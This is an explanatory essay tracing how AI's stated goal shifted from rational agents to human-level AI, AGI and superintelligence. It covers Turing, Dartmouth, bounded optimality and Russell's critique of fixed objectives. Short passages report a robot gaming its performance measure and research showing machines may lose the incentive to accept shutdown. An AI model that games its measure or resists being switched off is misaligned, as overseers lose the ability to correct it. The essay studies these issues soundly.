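# How the goal of artificial intelligence has been redefined since 2000: rational agents, human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

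## What AI set out to build before 2000

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. Researchers have worked under that name since 1955, but they have not always agreed on what they were trying to build, and the official answer has changed a good deal since 2000. Around that time the leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, taught students to build agents, which are programs that take in information about their surroundings and act well on it. An older version of Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence* gives the textbook definition of the field as "the study and design of intelligent agents", where an intelligent agent takes the actions that give it the best chance of success. The definition doesn't mention people, so a program that routes parcels efficiently satisfies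 it.

The companies that lead the field in 2026 describe their purpose very differently. OpenAI says it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible (*Our principles*, 2026). Google DeepMind expects AI, "and ultimately" AGI, to drive one of the greatest transformations in history, and in September 2026 it helped launch an institute on AGI (Curi, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta goes further and wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence, a word that usually means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain (Mion, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's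 hands*, 2026). By the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were asking AI laboratories to agree on how smart a superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

Some of this contrast exists because a textbook and a company mission serve different purposes. It is also misleading about the order of events. The founders of the field wanted to reproduce human intelligence in a machine, and the modest definition came after some four decades in which nobody managed it. The aim of 2026 is closer to the founders' aim.

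### Three aims and some terms

People who speak of "the goal of AI" may mean any of three things. Some want to explain how people think, so they write a program as a theory of human thought and check it against what people actually do, including their mistakes. Others want to build useful systems, which need only do their job. The most ambitious want to build a machine equal to a person. A program can meet one of these aims and fail another. One that solves school algebra with the same slips as a fourteen-year-old is a good psychological model but poor software. A program that never slips is good software, though it may tell a psychologist nothing about how pupils reason, and it is still no match for a pupil, who can also learn French and find the way home. *AI growing up*, an article in *AI Magazine*, attributes many of the confusing claims about the aims of AI to a misunderstanding of the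 kind of work its researchers do.

A few terms help distinguish the aims. An *agent* is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat is a very simple agent, since it senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. *Narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. The chatbots of 2026 can translate, write software and prove theorems. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, still contrasts human intelligence with AI on the ground that a program can solve only one problem, which was true of Deep Blue but is not true of these chatbots.

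*Generality* is the range of tasks a system can handle. *Performance level* is how well it does a task, usually in comparison with people. The two vary independently, and much later confusion comes from treating them as one. A pocket calculator is superhuman in performance because it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it is very narrow. A six-year-old child is far more general, able to talk, draw, climb stairs and pick up a new card game in a few minutes, though all below expert level.

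The last pair of terms compares machines with people. A *human-like* system works by processes similar to those of the human mind, as the algebra program with the schoolboy slips might. A *human-level* system does as well as people across the tasks that people do, whatever process it uses. No machine before 2000 came near this. An imaginary example is a program that could keep a firm's accounts, teach a class and learn a trade as well as ordinary people can, even if it did so by searching through billions of possibilities, which no brain could do. The field's founders did not distinguish sharply between the two terms, and for a time they had little reason to.

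### What the founders wanted

The name "artificial intelligence" first appeared in August 1955, in a funding application by the mathematician John McCarthy and three others for a two-month, ten-man summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that one could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. On this view, explaining minds and building them are almost the same job, because the same precise description would explain intelligence and let a programmer reproduce it.

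McCarthy and his colleagues hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. The proposal divided this work into seven topics, including networks of artificial neurons, how to measure the amount of calculation a problem takes, and the role of randomness in creative thought. They thought computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw a bigger obstacle in their own inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had.

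The proposal promised only a "significant advance" on one or more of the problems if the right people spent a summer on them, although *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023), a paper sympathetic to the later movement for general AI, says McCarthy expected to reach general human ability within a few months. The proposal did not define intelligence, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, or argue that machines could have it. It did divide the subject into parts that different people could work on separately, which is roughly what happened later.

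Five years earlier, the British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed something closer to a criterion for success. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaces it with a game. Answering the question would require defining "machine" and "think", and if ordinary usage fixed the definitions, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which Turing thought absurd. In the game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine does better the more often the judge guesses wrong. This game, known as the Turing test, measures only behaviour, so a machine can pass whether or not its internal processes resemble a human's.

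Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage of around a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Brooks reverses the figure and gives the machine a 70% chance of fooling the judge, which is a much stronger claim. He takes Turing's real aim to have been a machine that thinks as well as a person by the year 2000, and notes that Turing estimated the work would take sixty programmers fifty years. It is less clear how far Turing meant the game as a serious target for engineers. A later introduction to the paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who thought Turing had written it largely as "propaganda" to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers were more than calculating engines.

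Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who added their own pages to the Dartmouth plans, cared more about how people think. Their best-known program of the late 1950s, the General Problem Solver, simulated human reasoning in general terms, and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) reproduces part of its flow chart. The program had three types of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. It looked for a difference between the present situation and the wanted one, then for an operator that would reduce that difference. If the operator did not yet apply, the obstacle became a new difference to reduce. A traveller in London who wants to be in Paris can reason the same way. The difference is distance, which a train can reduce, but boarding the train requires a ticket, so the traveller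 first buys one.

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle named two views of such programs. According to *weak AI*, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more exactly. According to *strong AI*, a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands. Searle accepted the first view and argued against the second with a thought experiment. He imagined sitting in a room and answering Chinese messages by following a rule book, which convinces the people outside that he understands Chinese when he understands none of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, his argument rests on the premises that brains cause minds and that rules for handling symbols do not suffice for meaning.

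Later writers often use "strong AI" for human-level AI and "weak AI" for narrow AI, but Searle's distinction is about whether a program has a mind, not how general or capable it is. A machine could pass Turing's test, take over every job in a city and still have no mind in Searle's sense. Even if his argument succeeds, it therefore does not count against the engineering goal of building a machine equal to a person. That goal suffered setbacks because the machines did not work well enough.

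### The retreat to specialised programs

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Twenty years later they could do very little of it. One reason was that problems much larger than a puzzle involved too many possible steps. McCarthy and his colleagues had already remarked in the Dartmouth proposal that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient, and general methods such as Newell and Simon's improved on blind trial but still could not keep up as problems grew. Another reason was that early computers had hardly any means of sensing the world or acting on it. Brooks recalls that researchers therefore turned to games, logic and typed word problems, and then to the "blocks world", a simulated table with toy blocks that served for decades as the main test bed. They used it to make progress on problems that seemed to matter for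 human-level intelligence.

The programs that succeeded in practice were specialized rather than general. An *expert system* stored the knowledge of specialists in one field, often as several hundred rules of the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". The standard example is Mycin, a medical system that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described such systems as narrowly focused on a single task and using ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles. They added that the stored knowledge often came without any statement of its limits. A program like this cannot recognize when a case is outside its competence, although a junior doctor usually can.

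Expert systems were perhaps the first kind of AI to succeed commercially, and they revived the old confidence. More than 7,500 people came to the field's main international conference in Los Angeles in 1985. Japan's government had already begun the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason and converse. The project ended in 1992 without producing them, and by then many companies had found their expert systems costly to maintain and easy to break.

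According to *Man and Machine* (2013), by the end of the 1970s many researchers had moved into speech recognition, computer vision and other specialised areas with commercial uses, and funding and academic respectability had come to depend on such problems. A history of the field quoted in *A Roadmap for the Development of the "SP Machine" for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes the subfields as breaking off "to pursue singular goals in solitary splendor". The term "AI" had a bad reputation from about 1975 to 1995, according to *AI as IA* (2025), and people doing work once called AI now called it pattern recognition, data mining or decision support.

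By the 1990s, a researcher who aimed directly at the human mind risked looking naive. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) criticizes the Loebner prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's game, by comparing it to an imaginary prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded every year to whoever gets highest. After twenty-five years, the contestants are all still making springs, which win the prize but bring nobody closer to flying because the basic science does not exist yet. The paper argues that AI was in the same state, and that only those who underestimated the size of the problem tried to solve it directly.

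Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, was more hopeful. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) began from the same history. AI had first aimed at programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, and had then turned to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one area of expertise and useless outside it. But Nilsson claimed that a second transition was just beginning, back towards general, humanlike competence. The specialised work would still be useful, because general programs would use performance programs as tools, much as people use tools, and would have to learn which ones suited each problem.

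Nilsson made this case early and was still making it ten years later, when he proposed measuring progress by the jobs a machine could do. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats that proposal as the model of a pragmatic approach to general intelligence. Nilsson was right about the field's direction and about tools. The language models of 2026 routinely use calculators, search engines and chess programs for tasks they do less well themselves.

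Researchers disagree about whether the field had changed its goal in the meantime or only how it pursued that goal. Brooks, who worked in AI throughout, insists that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in full human intelligence, however narrow their results looked, and is impatient with newcomers who present AGI as a new ambition. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* argues instead that once the task was to reach a particular result, the intelligence that mattered was the programmer's, and researchers stopped considering how to build a system with general intelligence of its own. In chess, for example, people worked out how a machine could play, and the machine then followed their method. Both accounts may be accurate, but about different things. Brooks is probably a good witness to what his colleagues hoped for, but publication and funding did not depend on those hopes, and a vision program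 only had to see better than the last one.

*Man and Machine* reports that by the end of the 1990s most researchers had accepted that general, human-like intelligence could come from combining the programs for separate subproblems within a single agent. This approach resembles Nilsson's general program with its box of specialised tools. Anyone building such an agent has to define what it means for an agent to act well, and the definition in Russell and Norvig's textbook did not require the agent to resemble a human being.

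## The rational agent

Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first appeared in 1995, when researchers still defined AI in quite different ways. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the third edition, sorts eight published definitions into a four-box grid based on two questions. The first is whether AI concerns thinking or behaviour. The second is whether success means matching people or meeting an ideal standard called *rationality*, defined as doing the right thing given what one knows.

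| | Humanly | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Write programs that reason as people do, and check them against psychological experiments | Write programs that draw correct conclusions by the laws of logic |
| Acting | Write programs whose behaviour a judge cannot tell from a person's, as in the Turing test | Build agents that get the best expected result |

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver belongs in the top left box because they compared its steps with those of people solving the same problems. The logicians in the top right box had two difficulties. Much of what people know is too uncertain to state in logic, and a problem with only a few hundred facts can exhaust any computer's resources unless it has guidance on which steps to try first.

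Russell and Norvig chose the bottom right box, acting rationally. They thought logic too narrow a foundation because correct inference is only one way of acting well. Pulling back from a hot stove by reflex works better than thinking carefully first, and sometimes one must act even though nobody can prove which action is right. They objected to the human standard because human behaviour suits one particular environment and has no tidy definition. Rationality has a mathematical definition that applies to any environment, and an engineer can sometimes work back from it to a design that provably meets it. They compared AI with aeronautics, where the Wright brothers and others succeeded once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

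The choice would have seemed odd to many researchers twenty years earlier. Doyle, Dean and colleagues, in *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (1996), recall that early AI largely rejected the economists' idea of rationality, which assumed agents with unlimited time and memory. It also assumed that the agent already had a probability and a value for every contingency, but obtaining these was the programmer's whole problem. In Newell and Simon's approach, a program only had to find some action that would satisfy a stated goal. The economic idea became usable largely because of the Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend directly on which others. With such a network, a program did not need to store a separate probability for every combination of facts. By 1996 these networks were helping to diagnose diseases and faulty printers, and Doyle and colleagues expected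 economic rationality to "permeate much of AI".

### What counts as acting well

An agent can act well only by some standard, which *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) calls the *performance measure*. Russell and Norvig insist that somebody outside the agent must set it, because an agent that grades itself may decide after failing that it never wanted to succeed. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the measure might be the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, perhaps with deductions for noise and electricity. They warn in a footnote that agents often deliver what is measured instead of what is wanted. A clever robot could bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score very well. The owner wants a clean floor, but that is harder to measure.

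Which action is rational depends on the performance measure, everything the agent has perceived so far, the knowledge its designer built in, and the actions open to it. A *rational agent* takes, for every possible sequence of perceptions, the action with the best expected performance. That action can still turn out badly. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He acted rationally, because he could not have foreseen the door. A man who crosses a busy road without looking is not acting rationally, since looking first would have improved his prospects. This standard is weaker than that of the traditional "economic man", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as having perfect foresight of the consequences of each option.

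The rule for choosing an action is to calculate its *expected utility* and take the action for which the figure is highest:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

Here *a* is the action being considered, *e* is the agent's evidence (its perceptions so far and its built-in knowledge), and each *s* is a possible outcome. P(*s* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent takes action *a*, given evidence *e*. U(*s*) is the outcome's *utility*, a number for how good it is by the performance measure. The sign Σ means adding up the products of these two numbers for all possible outcomes.

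Suppose an automated taxi can take a motorway or a side road. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, an average of 28 minutes. The side road always takes 30. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of −28 and the side road −30, so the motorway is the rational choice, even if the taxi then gets stuck. If a traffic report raises the chance of a jam to one half, the motorway's average rises to 40 minutes and the side road becomes the rational choice. With the original odds, the side road is also the rational choice for a passenger who will miss a flight after 45 minutes and cares about nothing else. If catching the flight has a utility of 1 and missing it 0, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 and the side road 1.

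The rule is much older than computers. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces it from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed averaging the values of the possible outcomes by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later proposed averaging utility instead of money. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways can be described as maximising expected utility. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The theorem concerns only the consistency of preferences, so an agent that cares only about room temperature can meet its conditions.

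### The best program for a given machine

The rule is impossible to follow literally. A perfectly rational agent would choose the best action at every instant, but calculating expected utilities takes time, and the world changes meanwhile. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says that a field devoted to building utility-maximising agents would never get anywhere, because "we can't even maximize utility on a chessboard", a tiny and simple part of the world. Through the 1990s he looked for a definition of intelligence that a real machine could meet. Russell and Subramanian examine the candidate definitions in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

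*Perfect rationality* is the ideal just described. *Calculative rationality* drops the demand for speed, so a program need only eventually return the action that would have been best when it started computing. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) describes this as a requirement about whether a machine can compute the answer, regardless of how much work that takes. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end would qualify, although Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

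A program could first decide which calculations are worth making. Russell and Subramanian call the ideal version of this *metalevel rationality*. Simple forms of it work well in chess, where a program can save time by ignoring replies that no sensible opponent would make. But deciding what to calculate also takes time, and choosing the best calculation is often harder than choosing the move.

Their own proposal, *bounded optimality*, compares whole programs instead of single actions. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, though that number is 2 raised to a power of about 67 million. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody knows which program it is, but it must exist, whereas no program can play chess with perfect rationality. In symbols, the program to aim for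 is

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(*l*, *M*, **E**), taken over all programs *l* that run on *M*

where *M* is the machine, **E** is the set of environments in which it has to work, and V is the average utility that program *l* earns there, with likelier environments counting for more. "Argmax" means the program for which V is largest. The machine's slowness is part of the problem from the start, because a program that thinks for too long earns a lower V.

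Suppose a machine has two methods for making a decision. The careful method finds a choice worth 10 in 8 seconds, the quick one finds a choice worth 7 in 1 second, and each second of delay subtracts 1 from that value. The net value is 10 − 8 = 2 for the careful method and 7 − 1 = 6 for the quick one. Russell and Subramanian prove that, when each second subtracts a fixed amount, the best program in their simple class of agents runs only the method with the highest net value, which here is the quick one. A calculatively rational agent would use the careful method and get 2. A program that spent two seconds working out which method to use, and then used the quick one, would get 4.

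The best program for a task, such as playing chess or driving a taxi, also depends on the computer that runs it. On a machine four times as fast, the careful method is better, because it takes 2 seconds and scores 8, while the quick one takes a quarter of a second and scores 6.75.

Real deadlines are often uncertain. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters, and jams if the next letter arrives before it has finished with the present one. In their numerical example, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. A method of quality 0.7 that needs seven seconds finishes in time 30% of the time, so its average value is 0.21. A method of quality 0.5 that needs five seconds finishes in time 50% of the time, so its average value is 0.25. The lower-quality method is therefore better to run on its own.

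These proofs cover very simple agents. Nobody can search the space of programs for an agent as complicated as a taxi driver. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey that prefers bounded optimality to the alternatives, cites the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein's view that it is difficult to achieve in practice. Russell and Subramanian offer a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, on all but the easier problems, it would match the best possible program once its own machine was made faster by some fixed factor. This is easier to prove, but the factor may be large.

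The idea has perhaps influenced the study of people as much as it has influenced engineering. An essay published by Edge argues that psychologists who catalogue human irrationality may be judging people by the wrong standard. A decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if it takes more than a few seconds to make. Some apparent mistakes may be what a very good program would produce on slow hardware. Russell accepts this reading but doesn't want AI to copy people's habits, many of which he attributes to accidents of evolution.

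### Rational thermostats

By this definition, even a thermostat is rational, or very nearly. Suppose its performance measure is the number of minutes a day that the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees. With one sensor and one switch, no device could do much better than turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The thermostat does not need to understand its purpose. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's rival textbook, explains that the designer has embedded the preference for a pleasant temperature in the device. Russell and Norvig treat an ordinary clock in the same way, because it almost always does the right thing even though it perceives nothing.

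A good chess program is also close to rational within its small world, where it perceives the board, makes legal moves and scores points for winning. If the building catches fire, the program keeps searching for its next move, and this does not count against its rationality, because it cannot perceive the fire and has no action that would help. The program may play far better than any person, but under the definition this skill does not make it more rational than the thermostat, nor does its inability to do anything else make it less so.

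So rationality requires neither generality nor a minimum level of performance. Russell and Norvig note that a pedestrian with radar for falling aircraft doors would be more successful than the man in Paris but no more rational. By the same reasoning, a medical program given only the patient's temperature could be perfectly rational and usually wrong. Bounded optimality does set a level of performance, the best that a given machine can reach in a given set of environments, but someone has to choose the machine and the environments. They could choose a very wide set of environments, as Marcus Hutter did for his theoretical agent AIXI, but the definition does not require it.

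Whether this breadth is a defect depends on what the definition is for. Its defenders can reasonably say that it made the subject scientific. Researchers could describe a taxi and a letter sorter in the same terms, prove things about both, and borrow results from neighbouring fields. Control theorists minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise expected loss and economists maximise utility, so they all work on versions of the same problem. A researcher with a modest program could also say exactly how far it fell short of the best possible one, which was impossible if the standard was the human mind. Given these benefits, it is reasonable to accept that the definition also covers a thermostat, just as physicists accept that the laws of motion apply to a pebble as well as a planet.

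That argument supports using rationality as a yardstick, but not calling it the goal of a field, since an engineer who built a perfect thermostat would have reached that goal. People who defined AI this way generally stated their larger ambitions separately. Russell and Subramanian suggest describing AI as the study of bounded optimality, above all for complicated tasks on fairly powerful computers, which excludes thermostats. Russell and Norvig also want agents to have *autonomy*, meaning that their behaviour depends on their own experience. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way home still goes through the motions of plugging its nest, because evolution has built in the assumption that the ball is there. Russell and Norvig write that a truly autonomous agent should succeed in a wide variety of environments if it has time to adapt.

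Poole and Mackworth put some of this into their definition. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* treats intelligence as a matter of degree and includes learning from experience and flexibility when goals or surroundings change. By that account the thermostat has very little intelligence. The definition is less precise as a result, because it gives no formula for trading flexibility against success at a single task. Russell says that the field's long-term goal since its inception has been general-purpose AI, by which he means systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people can perform well. If he is right, the rational agent was a theory of how to reach that goal and never fully described it.

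### Whose objective?

Russell later came to think that the definition had a more serious fault. He calls the usual way of applying it the *standard model*, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel time, and a program that learns by trial and error maximises a numerical reward. This works for chess, where the rules supply the objective. Outside such artificial settings, Russell argues, people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly, and the more capable the machine, the more damage a wrong objective will do. The vacuum cleaner that fetches its own dirt is a harmless case. Russell's usual real example is the software that selects what people see on social media. He argues that if it is built to maximise clicks, it will learn to make its users' tastes more predictable, because predictable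 users are easier to satisfy.

Russell believes the mistake came from applying to machines a definition that suits people. A person can be called intelligent for achieving her own objectives because she is entitled to have them, but a machine is not, so it ought to pursue ours. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The fourth edition of the textbook (2020) addresses the criticism. Its publisher, Pearson, says that the new definition of AI systems no longer assumes an objective that is "fixed and known by the intelligent agent".

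Such a machine still maximises expected utility, but the utility is somebody else's, and the machine has to learn what it is. Suppose a household robot could sell its owner's old furniture. It estimates a 60% chance that the sale would please her, with a utility of 10, and a 40% chance that it would upset her, with a utility of −10. If the robot sells at once, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she knows what she wants, it sells only if the sale would please her, and the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to ask. It should let her switch it off for the same reason, since her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is about to do something she dislikes. A robot that was certain she wanted the sale would gain nothing by asking.

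The uncertainty helps only if the robot can learn more. If it could never consult her, it would average over the two cases and sell the furniture for the expected 2. Russell therefore makes human behaviour the source of information, which is the part of his proposal that critics have attacked most.

One difficulty is that the robot has less reason to defer as it learns, while people continue to make mistakes. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that its owner wants the furniture sold, and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Selling at once is now worth 9.8 and asking only about 9.4, so the robot sells without asking. That may be fine if it is right to be so sure. But in 2017 Ryan Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of human preferences makes it confident of the wrong thing, and so removes its incentive to obey a command to shut down.

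In 2024, Andrew Garber, Russell and several colleagues described a more awkward problem, which arises even when nobody makes a mistake. Earlier proofs had assumed that the person knows everything the machine knows. If the machine has information that the person lacks, the arrangement that serves the person best can include a machine that sometimes avoids being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational. This is not obviously bad, since a well-informed assistant may sometimes be right to carry on, but it means that a machine's uncertainty about people's preferences cannot by itself guarantee that people stay in control.

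In the same year, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues objected to making preferences the target at all. People's preferences are often incomplete, they change, and they can be a poor guide to what people value. Tan and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant should instead meet standards suited to its social role, much as we expect certain things of a doctor whatever a particular patient wants. The people affected should negotiate those standards. Russell had already listed conflicting and changing preferences among the open problems of his approach, so the disagreement is partly about whether these problems are details to work out or signs of a wrong starting point.

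AI's development since then has also made his proposal harder to apply. In 2022 Russell thought researchers would probably move over the following decade from relying on large neural networks alone to building systems from parts with a clear meaning in logic and probability. An engineer could write down the machine's uncertainty about human preferences in such a system. The leading language models of 2026 are still large neural networks, with no obvious place to represent that uncertainty. Their developers learn about people's preferences by asking them which of two answers is better. But the developers usually turn those judgements into a scoring rule and train the model to score as highly as possible, which brings back the fixed objective that Russell wanted to remove.

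## Human-level AI and artificial general intelligence

A program that follows the expected-utility rule can weigh the possible outcomes of an action only after somebody has listed them. The automated taxi compared a clear motorway with a jammed one because its designer had thought of traffic jams. John McCarthy, who named the field in 1955, believed that this kind of dependence on people was the main difference between the programs of the 1990s and human intelligence. Around 2000, he and other established researchers asked their colleagues to return to the field's original aim, which they called human-level AI. A few years later another group, with much less standing in the field, took up a similar aim under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two groups eventually shared workshops, but they started from different complaints, and their terms did not mean quite the same thing.

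### McCarthy's barometer

In a 1998 talk, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy argued that many researchers had redefined AI because progress had been slow and there was a demand to exploit what already worked. Some of their definitions left people to do work that a human-level program would have to do itself. McCarthy thought that taking these definitions seriously held back progress, especially by students.

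McCarthy had in mind the work of deciding what is relevant. *From Here to Human-Level AI*, an essay from the same period published in a journal in 2007, contrasts two situations. In a *bounded informatic situation*, someone has decided in advance which phenomena to consider. For example, astronomers who calculate a comet's path from gravity alone have decided to ignore the gas streaming off it. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. In the *common-sense informatic situation*, where people normally find themselves, the known facts are incomplete and nobody can say beforehand which others will be relevant. McCarthy thought that almost all AI programs, perhaps all, worked only in bounded situations.

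He illustrated the difference with a physics exam in which students must find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner expects them to measure the air pressure at the top and the bottom and calculate the height from the difference. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. To mark these solutions, the examiner needs some physics, such as the rule that an object falls about 4.9*t*² metres in *t* seconds, so that a three-second fall means a building of about 44 metres. The examiner must also know that people can get onto roofs, and that janitors know things about their buildings and may like presents. Nobody could list in advance everything an examiner might need to know.

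Assigning probabilities to a program's known options doesn't add the options it lacks. A program that marks answers about how to find a building's height with a barometer could assign a probability to every method on its list, but if bribing the janitor isn't on the list, calculating with those probabilities won't add it. McCarthy considered such a program bounded because a person had fixed the set of possibilities.

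A human-level program would have to draw the boundary for itself and redraw it when necessary. This requires *nonmonotonic reasoning*, in which, unlike in ordinary logic, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a travel agent who lists what a passenger needs for a flight does not mention clothes, because both assume that whatever the agent leaves out is normal. They would drop that assumption if the passenger arrived without clothes. McCarthy also wanted programs to accept additions to a problem without starting again, as a person can when told halfway through that a stopwatch is available.

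He hoped to achieve this by writing common-sense knowledge in extended forms of mathematical logic, as he had been trying to do since 1958. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else had made a start on one central part of the plan in almost forty years. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), the abstract of another talk, he argued that the field should judge basic research by whether it advanced the human-level goal. He noted that no program could learn any branch of science from the textbooks on the web, which he took as evidence of how far away that goal was. Language models have since learned a great deal of science from text, and they can discuss the janitor sensibly though nobody gave them a list of relevant facts. McCarthy seems to have identified the problem correctly but expected the wrong method to make progress on it.

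### Many methods, and tests a beginner could fail usefully

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth founders, shared McCarthy's impatience but not his faith in logic. In 2004 Minsky, Push Singh and Aaron Sloman reported on a symposium about machines with common sense that they had held in the US Virgin Islands. They complained that researchers had each developed one technique that worked well on one class of problem, and that many expected their own technique to replace the rest. The three thought no single method would ever be best.

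Minsky suggested matching methods to problems by how many causes a problem has and how much each one matters. Statistics suits problems with many minor causes. For example, a program can tell whether a patch of a photograph shows skin or cloud by adding up weak evidence from thousands of pixels. Logic suits checking a computer program, because a single wrong character can ruin it. Reasoning from similar past cases suits problems in between, perhaps including most of social life. A machine with common sense would recognise the type of problem, choose a way of thinking, and switch to another when it got stuck.

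Sloman proposed testing such a machine with a graded series of small scenes. In the simplest, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a high shelf. In later ones, the ladder is in the wrong place, too short, or in pieces. The machine also has to explain its actions. If someone asks why it is climbing, "To get the box" is a good answer, while "To increase my height above the floor" is true but useless. By the end of the series, it should refuse to climb a ladder with loose rungs and warn anyone else who is about to, because people can fall and don't like being hurt. An engineer could write a program for any one of these scenes, but it is much harder to write one that copes with the next variation.

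The participants disagreed about where to begin. Some thought a simulated world of blocks was too simple to teach common sense. Others preferred to start from a useful product, such as a search engine, and extend it. One objection was that somebody would find tricks that made the product work well enough, and progress towards anything more versatile would stop.

In 2005 Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, called the Turing test "a goal, not a test". He argued that it reduces many abilities to a single yes or no and doesn't show what a failed program needs to improve. It was also so far out of reach that hardly any researchers tried to pass it. Cohen had asked one program entered for the Loebner prize whether its nose was between its mouth and its eyes, and it could not answer.

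Cohen thought a good challenge should be achievable at first and become harder every year. He also wanted researchers to accept poor performance but insist on complete coverage of a subject. He considered brilliant chess programs a past achievement, but thought a program that could play any two-person strategy game, even badly, would be a good start. His own proposal, named after a student who wrote other people's term papers for up to $25 a page, was for programs to produce a five-page report on any subject. Early entries would string together passages from the web, and later ones would understand the question and write something original.

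Cohen's model was robot football, whose organisers aim to beat the human world champions within fifty years. From the first competition, the robots had to play whole matches, and they played very badly. Cohen suspected that there would still be no robot team able to play a game if the organisers had tested vision, navigation and teamwork separately. He compared this approach to childhood, because children are complete agents even though they do many things poorly. The chatbots of 2026, which write five-page reports on request, developed roughly as he recommended. Early language models could already write about any subject, though badly, and the quality of their writing improved in later models.

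### A new name

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of objects atom by atom. Gubrud feared that machines able to copy themselves would let rival states multiply their arsenals within days, giving an advantage to whoever struck first. He thought advanced AI could lead to the same dangers even if the nanotechnology never worked.

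Gubrud defines advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They must also be usable in essentially any part of industrial or military operations that would otherwise require human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not imitate the brain or be conscious.

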